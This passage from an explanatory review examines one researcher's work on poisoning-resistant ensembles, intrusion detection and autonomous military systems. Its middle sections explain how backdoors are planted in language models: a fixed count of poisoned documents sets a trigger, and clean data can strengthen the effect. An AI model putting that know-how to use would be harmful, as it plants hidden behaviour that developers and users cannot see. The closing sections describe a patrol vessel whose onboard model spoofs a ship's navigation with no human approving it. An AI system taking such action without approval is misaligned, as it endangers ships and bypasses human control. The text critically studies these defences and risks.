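The second test used 4,465 images that represent the behaviour of malware and ordinary programs, in five groups. With 20 percent of the labels flipped, 89.7 percent of the anti-clustering ensemble's answers were the same as before the attack, compared with 82.1 percent for the random split and 76.8 percent for the single network. Mauri and colleagues call this "certified accuracy", which is misleading. The figure describes only the attacks tested and is no guarantee against others. It also counts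 wrong answers that didn't change, and there were many of these because the network was only about 82 percent accurate on clean data, compared with around 95 percent for the best published result.

The tests also favour the defence because the simulated attacker ranks its targets by the same procedure that the defender uses to spread them out. An attacker with a different ranking might find examples that the defender considers safe.

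### Confining the risky examples

If the defender can identify suspicious examples, spreading them among all the models may be a mistake. In *Protecting machine learning from poisoning attacks*, Bena, Anisetti and colleagues (2025) tested sending the riskiest examples to one model so that the others could outvote it. The paper credits Damiani with helping to conceive the work, design its methods and supervise it, much as the 2023 paper does. Bena wrote the software and the first draft.

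The attacker here flips labels in only one class, for example by marking spam as harmless, to reduce recall, the share of spam that the filter catches. The defender checks whether each training example lies near the class boundary, whether its neighbours have the opposite label, and whether it is closer to the centre of the other class than to the centre of its own. One version of the defence counts how many of these conditions an example meets, and another treats an example as risky if it meets at least one.

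Bena (2025) explains in *New Paper Accepted* that the models were decision trees, in ensembles of 3 to 33. The team flipped between 2 and 11 percent of the labels and used the earlier hash-based ensemble as a baseline. The best method on the spam data counted each example's yeses and sent the examples with the highest count to one model. It raised recall by 0.02 over an undefended tree, while hashing raised it by 0.014. The test set has about 450 spam emails, so the best method caught about nine more than the undefended tree, and hashing caught about six more.

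The advantage grows as the attacker flips more labels. When at least 6 percent were flipped, the method achieved 58.5 percent of the gain available to a defender who knew exactly which labels were false, against 34 percent for hashing. At 5 percent or less, the risk-based methods were on average slightly worse than no defence. Treating an example as risky after a single yes, then sending all such examples to one model, cut recall by 0.468, probably because this rule flags so many examples that the other models have too few left.

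On the molecule data, the approach failed even when the false labels were routed perfectly, with an average recall of 0.722 compared with 0.793 for an undefended tree. The attacks hit molecules that are close together, so moving those to one model leaves the other models with little data from that region. Bena and colleagues then dropped this dataset from the main comparison, so their main result is based on one set of 2,719 training emails.

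They also set the thresholds for their checks separately for each attack, which a real defender could do only by guessing the attack correctly. As in the 2023 paper, the checks resemble the attacks. For example, one attack picks examples near the boundary of a support vector machine, and one check measures the distance to such a boundary. The small gains might shrink against an attacker who chose examples differently.

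If a defender knew which labels were false, deleting those examples would work best. On the spam data, deletion gave a recall of 0.874, compared with 0.845 for the best routing. The case for routing is that real risk scores are often wrong, and a good example sent to the sacrificed model still contributes something.

### Forests that barely need the defence

Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, found single random forests much more robust than Anisetti and colleagues did. Khan and Abusaqer flipped up to 20 percent of the labels in two datasets, one of 8,000 images of handwritten digits and one of 8,000 images of clothing. The forests never lost more than 0.75 points of accuracy. In the experiments by Anisetti and colleagues, a single forest lost more than 6 points on the Android, spam and molecule data when 20 percent of the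 labels were flipped.

The number of classes probably explains much of the difference. The image datasets have ten classes, and each flipped label goes to a random wrong one. If 20 of every 100 images of a given digit are mislabeled, each of the nine wrong labels gets only about two of them. With two classes, all 20 get the same wrong label. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, and a developer whose data has many classes and random label errors may not need an ensemble.

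However, Khan and Abusaqer warn that their result doesn't show that forests are robust in general. The forests were vulnerable to their second attack, a backdoor attack, in which the attacker adds a trigger, such as a small mark, to some training examples and gives them a label of the attacker's choice. The trained model behaves normally unless an input contains the trigger. With 5 percent of the images poisoned, the trigger worked on the forests at least 99 percent of the time, and accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed.

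None of Damiani's three ensemble papers tests a backdoor. Splitting those 8,000 images among 21 forests would give each about 381 images, 19 of them with the trigger. Each forest would have the same share of poisoned images as the full set but far fewer of them, so the value of splitting depends on whether the number or the share of poisoned images determines if a backdoor works.

### Number or share

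The damage from random label flips depends mostly on the share of labels flipped. With 35 percent flipped, Anisetti and colleagues' single forests lost between 17 and 23 points on all four datasets, although the number of false labels ranged from about 300 to over 4,000. True labels on similar examples counteract the false ones, so more clean data offsets more poisoned data.

Backdoors can work differently, because clean data doesn't normally contain the trigger and so has no examples that contradict the backdoor. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models from scratch with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, but 100 were not. The largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean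 text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest models' training data. The team also varied the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data.

In principle, this favors splitting the training data. Dividing 250 poisoned documents among 21 models would leave each with about 12, well below the 100 that failed to create a backdoor. But each model would also learn from only a twenty-first of the text, which would make it much weaker. Souly and colleagues did not test splitting. They tested simple backdoors and did not establish whether these survive later safety training.

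In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that adding clean data can make poisoned data more effective. They told Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in response to requests that mentioned the name Michael. The lists contained no German, and a fresh copy of the model trained on them never answered in German. When the team added 100,000 ordinary lists for requests without that name, the copy answered in German to 72 percent of new questions that mentioned Michael.

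In the poisoned lists, the task and the name always occur together, so the model cannot tell which one goes with German. The clean lists show that it isn't the task. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple formula for how strongly the model links the behaviour to the trigger:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

n_p is the number of poisoned examples and n_c the number of clean ones. The value q, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent the model's resistance to linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. The paper's illustrative values are a = 50 and c = 1,500. If q = 1, then 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03, and adding 100,000 clean ones raises L to 0.76. With the same clean data but only 100 poisoned examples, L is just 0.06, so it still depends on the number of poisoned examples.

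The share of poisoned data also matters. In a fixed set of 30,000 lists, German answers peaked when 30 percent of the lists were poisoned and disappeared when all were. Similarly, adding 9,000 clean digits to a small image classifier's training data raised the trigger's success rate from 9.8 to 60.5 percent on digits the attacker had never poisoned. But the clean data has to resemble the poisoned data. When the team replaced the ordinary number lists with general instructions, the German answers vanished. The formula also doesn't explain why very large amounts of poison sometimes work without clean data, and the language experiments cover only two small models.

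The finding is a reason to confine suspicious examples to one model in Damiani's ensembles rather than spread them across all the models. Assigning examples by hash gives every model a mixture of poisoned and clean data, the conditions in which this kind of backdoor works best. Sending the poisoned examples to one model would separate them from most of the clean examples that make them effective, and the other models could still outvote that one. This would work only if the defender could find the poisoned examples, and checks designed to catch false labels might well miss a list of ordinary numbers. A developer also could not rely on testing a supplier's data by training a model on that batch alone, since the backdoor might appear only after the batch is combined with the other training data.

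## Detecting hidden intruders and the case of an autonomous patrol vessel

A model that has withstood poisoning must still detect attackers, and the hardest to detect are already inside a network and doing very little. Damiani spoke about these attackers twice in 2019, at an ENISA meeting in Athens in June and in a Bahrain talk that also covered weapons that act without a human order.

### Signatures and slow attacks

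In *AI and Cyber Warfare*, his slides for the Bahrain talk, Damiani (2019) describes two kinds of signature, using text he credits to Wei Gao and Thomas Morris. An atomic signature matches a single event, such as the arrival of a known malicious file. A stateful signature matches a sequence of events, so the detector has to keep track of earlier ones. The length of time it does so is called the event horizon.

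Suppose a signature raises an alarm after five failed logins to an account within ten minutes. An attacker who guesses one password every 11 minutes never has more than one failure inside the ten-minute horizon, and can still try about 130 passwords a day. A one-day horizon would catch this attacker, but an attacker can evade any horizon by guessing more slowly, and longer horizons take far more storage. If a million phones each produce 1,000 events a day, the detector has to keep a billion events for a one-day horizon and 90 billion for three months.

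Machine learning instead detects departures from a system's normal behaviour. In his slides, Damiani calls the two methods "complementary, not alternative" and claims that learning makes signature-based detection more responsive and precise. He gives no measurements, but using both is sensible. Checking signatures takes little computation, and a match identifies the attack. A learned model can detect a new attack, and analysts can then write a signature for it.

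### A plan to watch millions of phones

Khalifa University's *Artificial Intelligence for Cyber Crisis Management Expertise Shared* (2019), a report on the Athens meeting, describes a more ambitious detector. Damiani's centre, the Emirates ICT Innovation Center and telecommunications partners wanted to collect events from millions of phones and other devices. These included the start and end of data connections, app use and the hand-over of a phone from one cell to the next. A probe with several SIM cards, which the centre had developed with Purdue University, would gather the events.

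A recurrent neural network would then look for rare events that belonged together. (The university calls it "recursive", a name that usually refers to a different design.) This type of network reads events one at a time and updates a memory after each. In its simplest form,

h_t = tanh(W x_t + U h_{t−1} + b)

where x_t encodes the latest event, h_t is the memory after that event, and training sets W, U and b. The memory is a list of numbers of fixed length, so it takes no more space after a year than after a day.

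However, the trace of an old event fades as new ones arrive. If 99 percent of it survived each new event, less than 1 percent would remain after 500 events, which is half a day's activity on a phone that produces 1,000 events a day. Networks with long-term memory, which the university had in mind, add gates that can retain an item for much longer. But the gates must be trained to select what to keep, which requires examples of attacks that unfold over months, and few organisations have many of those.

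The team planned to match the linked events to attack graphs, which describe how the steps of an attack connect. For example, a phone might install an app that contacts a server no other phone uses, then uploads data a week later during a busy hour. The whole sequence has far fewer innocent explanations than any single event in it. This is a better way to detect dormant malware than looking for a fixed traffic pattern, because such malware can send messages at random intervals and hide them in bursts of normal activity.

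However, somebody has to define the attack graphs in advance. In *Forecasting Cyber Threats and Pertinent Mitigation Technologies*, Almahmoud, Yoo and colleagues (2025), including Damiani, criticise an earlier method for relying on predefined attack graphs, which they argue cannot deal with previously unseen attacks. A neural network might recognise a variation on a known chain, but the same objection applies to a chain made of entirely new steps.

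The 2019 article gives no results, and the team does not appear to have published any since. Damiani led a project on detecting data theft from Android phones, but Khalifa University's listing gives no findings. *A Surrogate-Based Technique for Android Malware Detectors' Explainability*, which he wrote with Morcos, Al Hamadi and colleagues, is about helping analysts understand why a detector flags an app. That is useful for checking alarms, but it does not test the plan for millions of phones.

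### What EternalRocks did

The university's example of a dormant intruder is EternalRocks, a worm (a program that copies itself from computer to computer) that appeared in May 2017. An unknown author built it from seven US National Security Agency (NSA) tools that a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked, as Computer Weekly's *EternalRocks author throws in the towel after media attention* explains. It scanned the internet for Windows computers with an exposed file-sharing port and broke in through flaws in the file-sharing software. The university's article wrongly says that the NSA developed the worm and that it reached its victims through phishing emails. Training staff to recognise phishing would not have helped against EternalRocks, but installing Microsoft's patch or closing the port would have.

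Damiani said that the worm stays dormant "for months, even for years". The known version waited 24 hours before downloading its main component. Miroslav Stampar, the Croatian government security researcher who discovered it, thought he had caught it while it was still being tested. After the press coverage, its author replaced the attack tools with a dummy file and left a message saying that the worm was not dangerous. A worm of this kind could stay dormant for as long as Damiani described, but EternalRocks is poor evidence that one had. Even so, a 24-hour wait is longer than a ten-minute event horizon.

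### When most alarms are false

Suppose 100 phones in a million carry a dormant intruder, and a detector catches 99 percent of infected phones and wrongly flags 1 percent of clean ones. The detector finds 99 of the 100 intruders but also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 clean phones, so only about one alarm in 102 is real.

In general, if a share p of phones carries the intruder, the detector catches a share d of those and flags a share f of the clean ones, the chance that a flagged phone is infected is

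d·p / (d·p + f·(1 − p))

When p is tiny, the false-alarm rate f matters far more than the detection rate d. Raising detection from 99 to 100 percent finds one more phone. Lowering f has a much larger effect:

| False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 99 | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 99 | about 100 | 50% |

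A second detector with the same error rates would also help. If it checked only the flagged phones and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, it would leave 98 true alarms and 100 false ones. This is the best argument for Damiani's plan to link events, since several weak signs together can be strong evidence. The argument is weaker for pairing a learned model with signatures, because requiring both to agree would discard every new attack that has no signature yet.

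Damiani's work on drones has a similar problem. *Drone Pilot Identification by Classifying Radio-Control Signals*, which he wrote with Shoufan, Al-Angari and colleagues, presents a way to recognise who is flying a drone, so that a change of pilot could reveal a hijacking. Twenty trained pilots flew three routes, and a random forest identified the right pilot about 90 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for guessing. But a system that checked once a minute and erred in 10 percent of its checks would raise six false alarms an hour. A real hijacker would also probably be someone whose flying was not in the classifier's training data. *Identifying drone operator by deep learning and ensemble learning* (Alkadi, Al-Ameri and colleagues, 2021), which Damiani co-wrote, added data from the drone's motion sensors.

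### Malware that divides its work

*Hardening behavioral classifiers against polymorphic malware* (Mauri and Damiani, 2025) describes malware that hides by dividing its work among threads, which are parts of a program that run side by side. It divides the work at random and uses a different number of threads each time it runs. In the toy malware filter, ransomware that rewrites 20 files a minute is well above the cut-off of 12.5. If it uses four threads that each rewrite 5 files a minute, a filter that counts files per thread lets all four pass.

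Mauri and Damiani started from records of the system calls that real malware makes, which are requests to the operating system to do things like open a file or send data. They assigned the calls to threads using a statistical procedure that accounted for dependencies between calls. Splitting the calls this way greatly reduced the performance of five standard machine-learning models. In some cases, only a few threads were enough to cut accuracy to 50 percent, which is no better than chance on a test set with equal numbers of harmless and malicious programs.

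Their defence trains an ensemble on malware split in this way and combines the models with a voting rule that favours the minority. It detected up to 99.7 percent of this malware and was also more accurate than a single model against ordinary single-threaded malware. The rule is the reverse of the majority vote in Damiani's defences against poisoning, because only a few models may flag split malware and a majority vote would overrule them.

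Acting on a minority of models' alarms can increase false alarms. Under the simplest such rule, one alarm from five models is enough to flag a program. If each model wrongly flags 1 percent of clean programs and their errors are independent, the ensemble wrongly flags 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9 percent. On the million phones, that would mean about 49,000 false alarms. The 99.7 percent figure is a best case for detection and doesn't show whether the false-alarm rate would be low enough for a large network. The rule also gives a poisoner more influence, since corrupting one model could be enough to block harmless programs.

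### Forecasting threats three years ahead

Detection starts once an attacker has acted. Almahmoud, Damiani and their colleagues have also tried to forecast which threats will grow, so that defenders can invest in advance. In *A holistic and proactive approach to forecasting cyber threats*, Almahmoud, Yoo and colleagues (2023) studied 42 types of attack. The 2025 paper links the 26 types they had classed as emerging or rapidly increasing to 98 technologies that might help counter them.

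The data covers 138 months, from July 2011 to December 2022. It includes about 18,000 major incidents in 36 countries, mentions of each threat and technology in research papers, tweets about wars, and counts of public holidays. The team used the language model GPT-3 to extract relevant technologies from paper abstracts, and experts corrected the lists. A graph neural network, which learns how the series affect one another, took ten months of data and predicted the next 36 months.

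For each threat and technology, the team calculated a gap:

G = I / I_max − M / M_max

I is the number of incidents in a month, and M is the number of times research papers mention the technology. I_max is the highest monthly number of incidents for any threat, and M_max is the highest monthly number of mentions for any technology. If malware incidents were at 80 percent of I_max and mentions of a technology were at 1 percent of M_max, the gap would be 0.79.

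The largest forecast gap was between malware and application whitelisting, which allows only approved programs to run. This gap rose from 0.766 in 2023 to 0.837 in 2025. Almahmoud and colleagues recommend investing in technologies with large or growing gaps and giving less priority to those that are catching up, such as encryption.

This is a questionable way to choose investments. File integrity monitoring and darknet monitoring have almost exactly the same gaps with malware as whitelisting does, because researchers rarely mention any of the three and each gap is therefore little more than the number of malware incidents. A technology with few papers may be neglected, but it may also be mature or have failed. And encryption protects data when people use it, however many papers there are about it.

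The forecasts are moderately accurate. The team compared the model's total absolute error with that of always guessing each series' average over the test period, which is a demanding baseline because nobody could have known that average in advance. The best version of the model had 78 percent of the baseline's error, compared with 87 percent for ARIMA, a standard statistical method, and 134 percent for a recurrent network with long-term memory. Part of its lead may be luck, because it was one of five versions that differed only in how many predictions they averaged, and the other four had 81 to 85 percent of the baseline's error.

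Almahmoud and colleagues cite Shoufan and Damiani's study of disagreement among security experts as a reason to automate forecasting. They acknowledge that their own technology lists still depend on human judgement, that categories such as "malware" are broad, and that the system does not update itself as news arrives. The data ends a month after ChatGPT's release, so it contains almost no evidence of how generative AI would change attacks. The forecasts ran to December 2025, and anyone with the incident counts can now check them.

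### A patrol vessel that chooses its own action

In the Bahrain talk, Damiani divided military AI into two generations. The first, in use since the Second Gulf War, gives commanders better information. For example, a company commander might deploy one platoon based on video from another. Decisions become faster and better, but people still make them. In the second generation, a system can use information from one domain to act in another without going back up the chain of command.

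Damiani's example is an unmanned patrol vessel that meets a cargo ship flying the flag of a country under embargo. A deep-learning model in the cloud has analysed satellite images, estimated the ship's tonnage and compared its position with the likely route of another ship. It calculates that the cargo was very probably transferred at sea from a third country's ship, in breach of the embargo, and sends the patrol vessel a warning.

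A second model, on a small computer aboard the vessel, decides how to respond. It takes into account how reliable the warning is and how far the cargo ship is from its country's territorial waters. It can launch a drone to take close-up pictures, or it can transmit false satellite-navigation signals to send the ship off course. If those signals place the ship a kilometre north of its true position, an autopilot that tries to return to the planned route will steer a kilometre too far south. Other ships in range might also receive the false signals, and any of them could run aground.

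The onboard model uses reinforcement learning, which means that it has learned to choose actions that maximise a score. Damiani doesn't specify the score, but an invented one shows how much depends on it. Let p be the probability that the transfer happened. Diverting a guilty ship earns 10 points and diverting an innocent one costs 50, so the attack is worth

10p − 50(1 − p) = 60p − 50

on average. The drone is worth 2 points on the open sea but −5 near territorial waters, where the ship may escape before the pictures arrive. With p = 0.8, the attack is worth −2. The vessel therefore launches the drone on the open sea and attacks near the coast, on the same evidence. If the penalty for diverting an innocent ship were 100, it would launch the drone in both places. No officer orders the attack, but whoever sets the penalty has largely decided when it will happen.

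The value of p is also easy to overestimate, for the same reason as with the phones. Suppose 100 of 10,000 ships have made an illegal transfer, and the satellite model marks 95 percent of those and 5 percent of the rest as suspect. It marks 95 guilty ships and 495 innocent ones, so p for a marked ship is only about 0.16. An embargoed country's flag on the ship would raise that figure, but the controller needs an estimate of how much.

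### Tonnage, ballast and disguise

Damiani says that the satellite model reaches the right answer even if the captain takes on ballast water to hide a drop in tonnage, because its adversarial training included disturbances and concealment. He then gives the international formula for a ship's gross tonnage:

GT = K × V, with K = 0.2 + 0.02 log₁₀ V

V is the ship's interior volume in cubic metres. For a ship of 100,000 cubic metres, K is 0.3 and the gross tonnage is 30,000. Cargo and ballast do not change the gross tonnage, so this formula cannot reveal a transfer.

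Unloading cargo makes the ship lighter, so it floats higher. If the ship covers 5,000 square metres at the waterline, unloading 10,000 tonnes raises it by almost two metres. That would be hard to see in medium-resolution satellite images, where one pixel typically covers ten metres or more. Taking on 10,000 tonnes of ballast would hide even this change by returning the ship to its old depth. However, this would only help disguise the ship that unloaded. The embargoed ship gained cargo, so its captain would have to pump water out.

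Adversarial training adds correctly labelled disguised examples to the training data. It can teach a model to ignore a disguise that leaves other clues in the image, such as a second ship alongside. It cannot help if the loaded and unloaded ships look identical, and it gives no assurance against disguises the developers did not think of. For both reasons, Damiani is too confident when he says "therefore the classification takes place correctly".

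### Who decides, and who could interfere

Damiani told his audience that all the subsystems were already available. His examples were unmanned vessels and vehicles, automatic estimates of collateral damage and systems for deploying surveillance drones, all of which he said were on offer at trade shows. He did not mention the two parts that make the decisions: a model that can recognise from space that a transfer is taking place, and a controller that can be trusted to choose a navigation attack. In 2019 he had shown that much of the equipment existed, but not that the whole system would work.

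Whether a human has to approve such an attack may depend on how a government classifies it. The US Defense Department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons calls for human judgement over the use of force but exempts cyber capabilities. Damiani calls the false navigation signals a cyberattack. If the department did too, the directive might not require a person to approve them, even though they could wreck a ship.

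Damiani expected autonomous weapons to bring greater accuracy and better coordination, but he doubted that they would necessarily cost less to run and said that complex legal, economic, social and security questions remained. He also warned that because the models are software or firmware, an enemy can tamper with their code or pollute their training examples. Connecting several subsystems increases the risk, and he feared a "war between AI" in which each side generates patterns to deceive the other's models.

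The patrol vessel shows why the connections between components matter. If the embargoed country poisoned the satellite model so that it cleared that country's ships, the onboard controller could work perfectly and still never act against them. An enemy could also make the model flag innocent ships, which the controller might then attack. The drone offers some protection because it collects new evidence before anyone is harmed, but in Damiani's scenario the controller can skip it. Requiring the controller to always send the drone first would let some ships escape but prevent some of the worst errors.

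A December 2024 paper by Mehak, Damiani and others, which the University of Milan lists among Damiani's publications, also deals with the data that people and machines share. *A roadmap for improving data quality through standards for collaborative intelligence in human-robot applications* presents standards as a way to improve the data in human–robot work. Such standards could help with accidental errors in sensor readings, but an attacker can forge readings that meet them.
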